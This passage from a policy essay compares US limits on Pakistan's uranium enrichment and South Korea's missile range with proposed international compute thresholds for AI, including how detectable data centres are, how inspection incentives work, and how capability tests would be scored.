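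Adelman expected Zia to stop partly because Pakistan already had some bomb-grade uranium. A halt would therefore have frozen the stock at a dangerous level without undoing the breach. A graded target makes this kind of compromise possible, and the client gains more from it the longer the patron waits.

The White House did not take his advice. Prime Minister Mohammad Khan Junejo visited Washington in July and publicly affirmed the 5 percent commitment. That autumn a newspaper report, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, cited intelligence that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5 percent. One official thought Pakistan could assemble a bomb within two weeks, and another source said it was only "two screwdriver turns" away. A senior official insisted that the White House had told Junejo that a single bomb would end all US aid. Another, directly involved in monitoring the programme, doubted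 that the administration would act even if it found one. In practice the American red line had moved from 5 percent enrichment to a finished weapon.

In August 1987 Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium to more than 90 percent. Zia laughed and said the US government would have to accept his word. The previous month, US customs officers had arrested a Pakistani-born businessman, Arshad Pervez, for trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges. His arrest raised the question of whether to apply the Solarz amendment, a 1985 law that ended aid to governments that illegally acquired American goods for nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reports that Adelman wanted to apply the law, while the State Department worried about weakening Reagan's hand in talks with Moscow on Afghanistan.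 In January 1988, after a jury had convicted Pervez, Reagan invoked the amendment and immediately waived it.

Several people suggested smaller penalties. Congressman James Leach wanted a partial cut in aid, because the Solarz amendment put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable. Heavy penalties have the same problem in the worked model of ten small steps. Richard Kennedy, the ambassador responsible for nonproliferation, suggested linking the sale of airborne early warning aircraft to nuclear restraint. Norman Wulf of ACDA proposed withholding the aircraft until Pakistan cut its enrichment, and an unidentified reader wrote "NO" beside the proposal. The administration tried none of these ideas, so we cannot tell from the record whether a proportionate penalty would have worked.

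### What it meant to possess a bomb

Congress had meanwhile attached the full penalty to a different condition. In March 1984 a Senate committee voted to stop military sales and aid to Pakistan unless the president certified that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing or acquiring a nuclear explosive device. Six days later, by nine votes to eight, the committee replaced this with a weaker version, which became law in August 1985 as the Pressler Amendment. The president now had to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler*, by a nuclear historian at the University of Lahore, argues that the amendment protected the aid programme because the president could not have signed the stricter version.

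The new condition sounded binary, but it depended on the meaning of "possess". State Department lawyers concluded that a country possessed a device if it had assembled one or had all the parts, even if it kept them in different places. A country that lacked one or more essential parts did not possess a device, even if it had chosen to stop just short. The lawyers acknowledged grey areas, particularly over when such a country had decided to stop.

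Adelman gave a similar definition in his 1986 memorandum, writing that the United States counted a country as possessing a device if it had everything it needed to assemble one in a short time. Since Pakistan now had enough uranium, he could no longer see how his agency could support the certification under that definition. Reagan certified anyway that October, and again in 1987 and 1988. Bush (1989) did the same on 5 October 1989 in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*.

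According to the Dawn article, Washington had told Pakistan before the law passed that the certifications would continue as long as the existing aid package lasted. If so, Zia had good reason to think he could ignore the 5 percent limit. The certifications of the next few years are consistent with this account, but also with an administration that was improvising.

In October 1990 President Bush did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb, and most military and economic aid stopped. Senator Larry Pressler, after whom the law was named, told the Senate that Pakistan could not take delivery of 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered (Pressler 1995). Nobody had publicly proved that Pakistan had a bomb. Pressler himself wrote in 1991 that "we do not know for certain" whether it did (*Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program*, The Christian Science Monitor). His amendment ended aid anyway unless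 the president would vouch for Pakistan. A patron can avoid some of the difficulty of proving a breach by making support depend on an official certifying the client's compliance, but this works only if that official is prepared to refuse.

The cut-off may have achieved part of what the 1984 letter had not. NonPro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) summarises a British government file on a later meeting in Islamabad, where the American official Bartholomew discussed three conditions for restoring the certification. The Pakistanis said they had met the first two by no longer producing highly enriched uranium or turning it into metal. They refused the third, which was to destroy the bomb cores they already had, and cited domestic politics. Bartholomew replied that the president could not sign while Pakistan had the cores. Pakistan had made false statements about enrichment before,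 but if its first two claims were true, it stopped production after the cut-off and kept what it had accumulated before it.

Congress gradually relaxed the penalty. In 1996 it allowed economic aid again and released more than $330 million worth of embargoed military equipment. Glenn (1997), in *Foreign Operations, Export Financing, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 1998*, complained that Pakistan had acquired thousands of ring magnets for its centrifuges at about the time Congress was debating this change. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own within three weeks.

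### South Korea's missile limits

In 1979 South Korea agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms in exchange for American missile technology. Kim (2021), in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*, explains that Washington hoped to frustrate any South Korean ambition for a nuclear force. A few years earlier it had stopped Seoul from buying a French reprocessing plant, and the missile limit would make a bomb harder to deliver if South Korea built one anyway.

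The two governments then revised the limits four times before ending them.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | South Korea sought US missile technology |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship and shelled an island in 2010 |
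| 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korea was advancing quickly and had carried out its sixth nuclear test |
| 2020 | 800 km | None | South Korea wanted solid-fuel rockets to launch satellites, and the limits on these ended |
| 2021 | None | None | Presidents Biden and Moon ended the guidelines at a summit |

Defense News dates the first increase to 1997, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) dates it to 2001 and links it to South Korea's entry into the export group. The later date is more plausible because the new limit matched the group's threshold of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms.

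The original agreement needed both numbers, because a missile flies further with a lighter load. A rocket's final speed, if air resistance and gravity are ignored during the burn, is

exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel is gone)

and over moderate distances its range grows roughly with the square of that speed. Take an invented missile with a casing of 1 tonne, 6.4 tonnes of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2.45 kilometres a second. With a warhead of 2 tonnes it reaches about 800 kilometres. With 1 tonne it reaches about 1,260, and with half a tonne nearly 1,700. Once the payload cap had gone, South Korea could build a missile that respected the range limit with a heavy warhead and would exceed it with a light one.

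### How far Seoul complied

South Korea built such a missile, the Hyunmoo-4, and first tested it in 2020. It reportedly carries 2,000 kilograms to a distance of 800 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that with half that load it would count as a medium-range missile, which the United States defines as one with a range of 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres. Carnegie considered the missile the most serious challenge to the spirit of the guidelines, although South Korea had kept to their letter. In Altman and Miller's terms, the limit had become incomplete, partly because the United States had agreed to drop the payload cap.

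The best evidence that the limits held South Korea back comes from Nam Se-gyu, a former head of its weapons development agency. He told Defense News in 2021 that the country had long had the technology for longer-range missiles but could not make them because of the guidelines. Nam had an interest in presenting his agency as capable and law-abiding, but Seoul's conduct supports his account, since a government secretly ignoring the limit would have had less reason to spend years negotiating over it. In earlier talks Seoul had hoped for 1,000 kilometres, enough to reach almost all of North Korea from the southern island of Jeju, and in 2012 it settled for 800.

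Outsiders could see only some of this compliance. Radar can show how far a missile flew in a test, but not how far it could have flown with a lighter payload. The guidelines were still classified when they ended, so nobody outside the two governments could compare the missiles with the full text. South Korea could have exceeded the limit by 10 or 20 kilometres without the public learning of it. Washington was better placed to notice, since it had supplied some of the technology and had forces in the country.

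Lanoszka notes that South Korea continued to violate nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s, after American pressure had apparently ended its weapons programme. For a few years, then, it was breaking rules on nuclear material while subject to the new limits on missiles, so its compliance with the missile limits can't be explained simply as a general habit of obeying Washington.

### Why the limits rose

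South Korea's limits loosened over time, mainly because of North Korea. When the guidelines began in 1979, North Korea had not yet flight-tested its first Scud missile. Over the following decades it built a large missile force and then nuclear weapons, so the cap became a greater handicap for South Korea and less attractive to the United States, which would have to fight beside South Korea. The 800-kilometre limit was just enough for South Korea to strike any point in the North from the southern city of Daegu.

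Other motives mattered more towards the end of the guidelines. South Korea wanted its own surveillance satellites, partly to meet the conditions for taking wartime command of its forces from an American general. Some observers thought the Biden administration also wanted a stronger ally against China. The guidelines ended alongside other signs of goodwill, including South Korea's agreement to pay more towards the cost of the alliance.

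A graded limit was useful here because the two governments could adjust it. When a client's needs grow, the patron can raise the limit a little and still require the client to ask. Under a ban on all ballistic missiles, the United States would have had to either enforce the ban against a threatened ally or drop the ban. But each increase in the limit made the next easier to justify. South Korea went from a limit of 180 kilometres to no limit, with American consent at every stage, and by the end the guidelines no longer prevented it from building missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead well beyond North Korea.

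The United States has also begun to loosen its position on nuclear fuel. When Lanoszka was writing in 2018, agreements with Washington still barred South Korea from reprocessing. The two countries' 2015 civil nuclear agreement allows South Korea to enrich uranium to less than 20 percent, but only with American consent. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it supported the process that would lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to that agreement and US law, but it did not yet give permission to build a plant.

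If Washington permits South Korea to enrich uranium, it will replace a simple ban on enrichment with a limit that depends on a percentage and on inspection. A ceiling just below 20 percent would also let South Korea build up considerable nuclear latency. The missile guidelines suggest that South Korea might respect such a ceiling but later ask for a higher one.

### Explanations for the different outcomes

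Washington's need for Pakistan in the Afghan war explains more of the Pakistani case than the graded nature of the limit does. In the worked model, small breaches can go unpunished, but Pakistan's breach was large. It enriched uranium to more than 90 percent after promising to stay at 5. Evidence was not the main problem either, because the chance of detection was high and American officials were sure enough to confront Zia twice. But the chance of punishment was close to zero. A clearer limit would not have changed that, because Washington was unwilling to punish even the full breach, let alone part of it.

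The evidence for the Afghan explanation is strong, because officials gave this reason in secret papers as well as in public. In September 1985 the CIA judged that if Washington cut aid over the nuclear programme, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up his work on the bomb. Pakistan depended on American weapons and money, but the United States lost much of its leverage because it also depended on Pakistan.

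The timing fits less well. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, but Bush still certified Pakistan that October and stopped only a year later. The continuing Afghan civil war may account for the delay, or Pakistan's programme may have advanced so far that Bush could no longer certify it even on a generous reading of "possess". Either way, after the Soviet occupation ended, the United States had less to lose by applying a law that had been in force since 1985.

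American officials defended the aid differently, telling Congress throughout the 1980s that conventional weapons would make Pakistan feel secure and so reduce its wish for a bomb. In 1987 Assistant Secretary of State Richard Murphy argued that public ultimatums would weaken American influence. The argument about security is close to the conventional view of alliances that Gerzhoy disputed, and Pakistan's record counts against it, because enrichment continued while the F-16s arrived. The officials might reply that Pakistan would have moved faster without the aid.

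The best argument that the graded limit itself mattered comes from comparing it with the ban on testing. Both applied to Pakistan during the same war, and Pakistan broke the limit on enrichment but kept to the ban. An administration that wanted to continue sending aid could keep intelligence about enrichment largely to itself, at least until it leaked, but it could not have hidden an underground explosion. Zia had promised not to embarrass Reagan, and a test would have embarrassed him at once.

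But the comparison is imperfect, because Pakistan had been told explicitly that it would lose the aid if it tested, while the letter on enrichment was vaguer. Pakistan also needed highly enriched uranium for a bomb but could do without a test. Handwritten comments on a 1985 State Department paper suggested that Department of Energy experts thought Pakistan could have high confidence in its design without a test. And Pakistan did not test for more than seven years after the aid stopped, so fear of losing the aid cannot be the only reason it held back.

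South Korea differed from Pakistan in almost every respect that might affect compliance. It had a US defence treaty and US troops, it had received technology in exchange for the limit, and it could ask for a higher limit when it needed more range. Extending a missile's range from 180 to 250 kilometres was also worth far less to South Korea than a bomb was to Pakistan, which faced a larger rival in India. These differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of a graded target from the two cases.

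South Korea still appears to have complied, so such limits do not always fail. Pakistan's enrichment shows that good intelligence and a dependent client do not guarantee success. Neither case shows how a client would treat a small excess over a limit that its patron was ready to enforce, because Pakistan far exceeded a limit that Washington was not ready to enforce, and South Korea is not publicly known to have exceeded its limit.

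## Limits on computing power for AI

American officials knew enough about Pakistan's enrichment to confront Zia twice, and radar could track South Korea's missile tests. A patron that wanted to limit a client's AI would usually know less. Most people who have drafted such limits have chosen to restrict compute because it is the part of AI development that a foreign government has the best chance of finding and counting.

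### Why drafters chose compute

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. They quote an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Chips are detectable because they fill buildings and use a lot of electricity, excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell them, and quantifiable because anyone with the records can count their operations. Training data and algorithms are harder to regulate, because researchers have no standard measure of data quality and an engineer can carry an algorithm abroad in their head.

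A compute limit also applies before a dangerous system exists. Systems trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so the size of a planned training run roughly indicates how capable the resulting system will be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who published a draft treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have preferred to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for.

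Drafters use "compute" in two senses. It can mean the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP, or the speed a group of chips could reach, measured in FLOP per second. The first is like the uranium a plant has enriched, and the second is like the centrifuges it has installed. Outsiders are more likely to see the equipment than how its owner has used it.

### Lines in law and in treaty proposals

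The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the European threshold as in force and notes that neither measure covered the compute used to run a finished system.

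Neither measure banned a run for being too large, so neither shows how developers or governments respond to a ban. Both also relied on developers' own reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run.

Treaty proposals go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which set a limit on computing power above which training would have to stop. These four are the MIRI draft and the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

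| Measure | Line in FLOP | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for the developer |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | A report to the government |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | A ban, with monitoring from 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | A temporary halt |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | A ban, with licences from 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | A ban, with licences from 10²⁵ |

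The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. The drafters share much the same worry, but they would have lost Schelling's game, in which players win only if they all write down the same limit. They all chose powers of ten. Round numbers like these stand out somewhat, but several fall in the relevant range, and there is no physical reason to prefer one over another.

The thresholds are also under pressure to move in opposite directions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to spare local firms. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The largest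 training runs have probably already exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A dependence-based threat would need a compute threshold that keeps everyone below a dangerous ability, since the threat's purpose is to stop the client from getting that ability. Such a threshold has to fall as developers learn to reach the ability with less compute, whereas one meant to pick out the few most advanced systems has to rise as ordinary systems reach it.

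### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to agree in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep using systems trained before the agreement, but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The ban would apply at a threshold well below the compute developers already use. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and because they expected better algorithms to achieve more with the same compute.

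Separate rules would apply to the chips. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type and number of chips in these clusters, and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. Governments would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips.

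The draft puts the United States and China in charge, and each could veto the other's proposals. Most other states would be closer to clients. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the equipment to make them, and the chips and equipment would be open to supervision. Members could keep using their chips but could not sell more to states that stayed out.

### Why better algorithms push the line down

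Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need less than 10²⁴ in about two years, so a ban starting at 10²⁴ would no longer prevent it. In a little over six years it would need less than 10²², and monitoring that starts at 10²² would no longer cover it either.

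The true rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the annual improvement at a factor of 2 to 6. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10, with individual estimates ranging from 2 to 400, and calls the method behind it quite unreliable. To have the same effect, the line would have to fall tenfold every year if the annual factor is 10, or every seven months if it is 60.

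Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind present language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump could make a patron's limit outdated with very little warning if the patron had planned for a steady decline. Finished systems can also make up for less training by working longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a system that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts.

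These rates may be too high for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help most in large runs: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If most progress has been of this kind, a developer confined to small runs would gain less from it than the averages imply, and the line could fall more slowly.

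But developers focused on large runs because they had the compute for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured scale, but notes that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. An effective cap would therefore encourage research that weakens it. The longer the cap lasted, the less complete it would become, in the sense used earlier for red lines.

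MIRI proposes restricting the research too. Its draft would forbid work that greatly increases the abilities of general-purpose systems or cuts the compute they need, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Barnett thinks some such restriction would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. Restricting research would help keep the limit in place, but it would also draw the patron into disputes over ordinary research, as Washington found with Taiwan's small laboratory, and an idea for a better algorithm is much harder to find than a laboratory.

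A falling threshold also weakens assurance. In the earlier example, a client that could accept one tightening of a limit did better to refuse it if it thought the chance of nine more was above 44 percent. Here the client would know from the start that more were coming. A schedule or formula agreed in advance would help, because each reduction would then be part of the original bargain. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a system reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier systems needed. The MIRI draft gives members outside its governing council less protection. The head of its technical body could immediately change the threshold for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous, and after that only the United States, China and any state they had admitted to the council would have a vote.

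### What outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre must be before outsiders can't find it. They combined published data on chip sales, satellite images, buildings and electricity use, without running a new search, and worked out which signs of a data centre disappear as it shrinks.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs the kind of cooling equipment normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

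A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also less useful for identifying smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of other businesses have power demands similar to those of the smallest sites.

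The best direct test used a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that detection gets much worse below that size. Concealment makes detection harder, and they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

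Sales records can fill some of the gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, gives the location of only 15 percent of the chips.

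The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, which shows that detection is possible at that size but leaves open whether intelligence agencies can do better. The study considers only specialised AI chips. It leaves out legal obstacles, disputes over sovereignty and what anyone would do after finding a breach, so it bears on how likely a patron is to notice a breach, but not on how likely the patron is to punish one. Both authors acknowledge these weaknesses. They have also helped to write proposals for international limits on AI, which makes their doubts about enforcement more persuasive.

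MIRI's researchers are somewhat more hopeful. They think intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Yet their plan would register every cluster above 1,000 within ten days and every one above 100 within a hundred days. It relies on mandatory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians, all of which work much better with the host government's help. This approach is reasonable if the owner is a company evading its own government, but if the client government itself wants to break the limit, the patron has to rely mainly on its own intelligence and its suppliers' records.

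### From FLOP to buildings

According to the MIRI draft, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so 1,600 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. They would draw about 1.6 megawatts, a sixth of what Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. The draft assumes a fast number format and efficient use of the chips. At the slower rate in the earlier worked example of a training run, 1,600 H100s would need about 18 days, which hardly changes the conclusion.

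A developer with more time needs fewer chips. The next table uses the draft's rate to show how many H100s would reach each proposed limit in 100 days.

| Limit in FLOP | H100s needed | Approximate power | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 117 | 0.12 megawatts | Little more than a container |
| 10²⁵ | 1,170 | 1.2 megawatts | A building with ordinary chillers |
| 10²⁶ | 11,700 | 12 megawatts | Unusually large cooling equipment |
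| 10²⁷ | 117,000 | 117 megawatts | A very large site and its power supply |

The strictest limits are the hardest to enforce from outside. A patron could probably see a site able to break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, but could easily miss one able to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. A smaller site that is harder to see could still break the higher limit by running longer, since about 3,200 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

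Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given AI ability. If that compute falls to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that now requires 11,700 chips running for 100 days will require about 1,300 chips for the same period in two years and 144 in four. If it falls to a tenth each year, the ability will require 117 chips in two years.

Satellite images also show only the building. Suppose a client has declared a site with 1,600 H100s and exceeds the 10²⁴ limit by 10 percent. It has run the chips for about 18 hours too long, and the site looks the same from outside. An estimate based on the site's electricity use would be subject to measurement error, as the seismic readings of Soviet tests were. The patron would need inspectors inside, or records it could trust. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring of known sites can work, because inspectors who cannot establish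 what the chips are doing can insist that the owner switch them off. That would be a severe remedy for an 18-hour overrun, since the owner would also lose the chips' permitted uses.

### The comparison with centrifuge plants

Uranium enrichment went through a similar change. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needed huge plants, which Bernstein described in *Science & Global Security* as among the largest roofed buildings in the world and good targets for thermal imaging. A centrifuge plant with the same output uses about a tenth of the energy and roof area.

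*Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6* (Kemp, 2008) explains why a secret centrifuge plant is hard to find. From above, it looks like other industrial buildings and gives off no distinctive heat. Most of its pipes operate below atmospheric pressure, so very little uranium gas leaks out to sample. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a later article by Kemp that describes a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. On the draft's figures, 1,600 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices.

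Researchers responded by looking for other signs. Kemp proposed searching for the plants that prepare uranium for the centrifuges, which might be easier to detect. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) studied the signals from the centrifuges' motors. Governments have also found secret plants through ordinary intelligence, as the United States did at Kahuta in 1979. A small programme can therefore still be detected. AI chips are easier to trace in one respect, because a few companies make nearly all of them and the patron can follow new chips from the factory.

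In other respects, limits on AI are harder to enforce. An undeclared centrifuge plant is suspicious in itself, whereas a room of AI chips may belong to a bank or a university. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and a client can ship it abroad. But a trained model is a set of files, about a terabyte for the largest openly available models, and Barnett argues that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. In the earlier example of ten small steps, a patron that could not reverse the steps already taken soon had too little left to protect. A single breach that produces a trained model may leave the patron in the same position.

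### Making the breach categorical

A patron could avoid arguments over FLOP by punishing any unregistered chip, or any refusal to admit inspectors, as a breach of the agreement. This would be closer to Washington's approach to South Korea in the 1970s, when it objected to a reprocessing plant without first having to measure any plutonium. The MIRI draft already has a similar rule. Members are to assume that unauthorised AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the draft's limits on training, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

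A refused inspection is the better of the two lines. Under the draft, once the United States and China had agreed on an inspection, a government would have 24 hours to open the suspected site, and officials could watch the site in the meantime. After 24 hours, the inspectors have either been let in or not, so there is no measurement to dispute. A client that refuses has publicly made a choice, much as it would by testing a bomb.

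A ban on unregistered chips is a less clear line than it sounds. The draft requires registration only above 16 H100-equivalents, so a laboratory that fails to register after buying its seventeenth H100 commits the same breach as a government with a secret data centre. The patron could instead require registration of every AI chip. But with 20.2 million chips in the world, an error in one record in a thousand would produce about 20,000 breaches. The rule would then need an allowance for honest mistakes, like the "whoops" clause for nuclear tests, and someone would have to set its limit.

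Neither rule is complete. A client could register every chip and admit every inspector but still exceed the training limit at a declared site, unless the inspectors could tell what the chips were doing. It could also use better algorithms to train more capable systems within the limit, or get more from existing systems by running them for longer. Clusters small enough to escape registration would become more useful every year. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but if algorithms improved threefold a year, after four years the same chips could match the result of today's 10²⁴ run in about nine days.

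Inspectors also have to know where to ask, because a client never has to refuse an inspection of a secret site that nobody suspects. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country. Suppose, hypothetically, that a client's secret site could be in any of 200 similar buildings. Twenty random inspections a year would have a 10 percent chance of reaching it. In the earlier example, where a breach was worth 12 to the client and the patron's support was worth 200, a 10 percent chance of losing that support was enough to deter the client. If the client thought the patron would carry out its threat only half the time, the chance of losing support would fall to 5 percent and the client would go ahead with the breach.

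Whether the patron should carry out the threat depends on what the breach reveals about the client. In the model of ten small steps, the patron lost 60 by withdrawing support and 100 from a full breach. A refused inspection does no damage in itself, so the patron should withdraw only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the client is heading for the full breach. Suppose the patron initially puts that chance at 15 percent, and expects a client planning a full breach to refuse inspection nine times in ten and an innocent client to refuse one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the chance to 61 percent, just above the threshold. If innocent clients would refuse one time in five, the chance rises only to 44 percent, too low to justify withdrawal.

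Innocent clients have reasons to refuse inspections. Barnett expects states to resist inspections of military data centres and classified research, whether or not they are hiding anything forbidden. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. A refusal can therefore bring a severe penalty on a state that does not have what the inspectors were looking for. The MIRI draft tries to make refusals rarer by limiting inspectors' access at sensitive sites and letting the inspected state approve the team. Each concession gives an innocent client less reason to refuse, but also makes it easier for a guilty one to admit inspectors without showing them much.

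An unregistered cluster of 20 chips is weaker evidence. If a client with a secret plan would certainly have one, and half of innocent clients would also have one by mistake, the patron's suspicion rises from 15 percent to only 26. Withdrawing protection over it would be absurd, and the draft does not require that. Its penalties start with extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions, and it allows force only as a last resort, when "necessary and proportionate".

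A severe penalty is much easier to justify for a large site. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s would have cost more than $300 million in 2025, and a government is unlikely to leave them off a register by accident. If only one innocent client in twenty would make that mistake, finding an unregistered site of this size would raise the patron's suspicion to 78 percent. Large sites are also the ones outsiders can find. So a patron could keep its heaviest threat for unregistered facilities above 10,000 H100-equivalents and use smaller penalties for smaller omissions.

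A client that wanted to train in secret would then build below that size, just as states that wanted a bomb without a break with their patron avoided testing one. If the training limit were 10²⁴ operations, staying below that size would slow it down little, because 1,600 H100s could do a run that large in a week. At a limit of 10²⁶, the same chips would need two years, which gives the patron time to learn of the site by other means. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, a client that starts two years later could get the same result on those chips in just under twelve weeks.

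## Limits on AI capabilities and uses

Computing power is only an input, so a limit on it loses its effect as developers learn to do more with less. A patron could instead limit what a client's AI systems can do, or what the client does with them. Both limits would address the danger more directly but would be harder to check, because satellites cannot photograph an ability and a forbidden use may require nothing beyond what a permitted use requires.

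### What a capability limit would forbid

A capability limit forbids a client from developing or keeping a system that can do a certain thing, however little compute went into it. MIRI lists three candidate capabilities from the 2025 sabotage proposal: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

Enforcing such a limit requires a test of the ability. Inspectors choose a set of tasks, give the system tools and time, score its attempts and compare the score with the limit. The result is nearly always a matter of degree. The non-profit METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested in 2025 that five more doublings might take AI to tasks of 40 hours, which implies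 a starting point of about 75 minutes. A limit of 40 hours on this scale would be no more salient than one of 35.

Inspectors can easily reduce chance errors in such a test by using more tasks. Suppose a system is allowed to solve at most half of a certain kind of task, and inspectors try it on 100 of them. To keep false accusations below 5 percent, they should object only if it solves 59 or more. They would then have only about a one-in-four chance of catching a system that can really solve 55 percent. With 1,000 tasks, they could object at 527 or more, and would have a 93 percent chance of catching the same system. The seismologists who measured Soviet nuclear tests could not reduce their errors this way, because they could not request more explosions.

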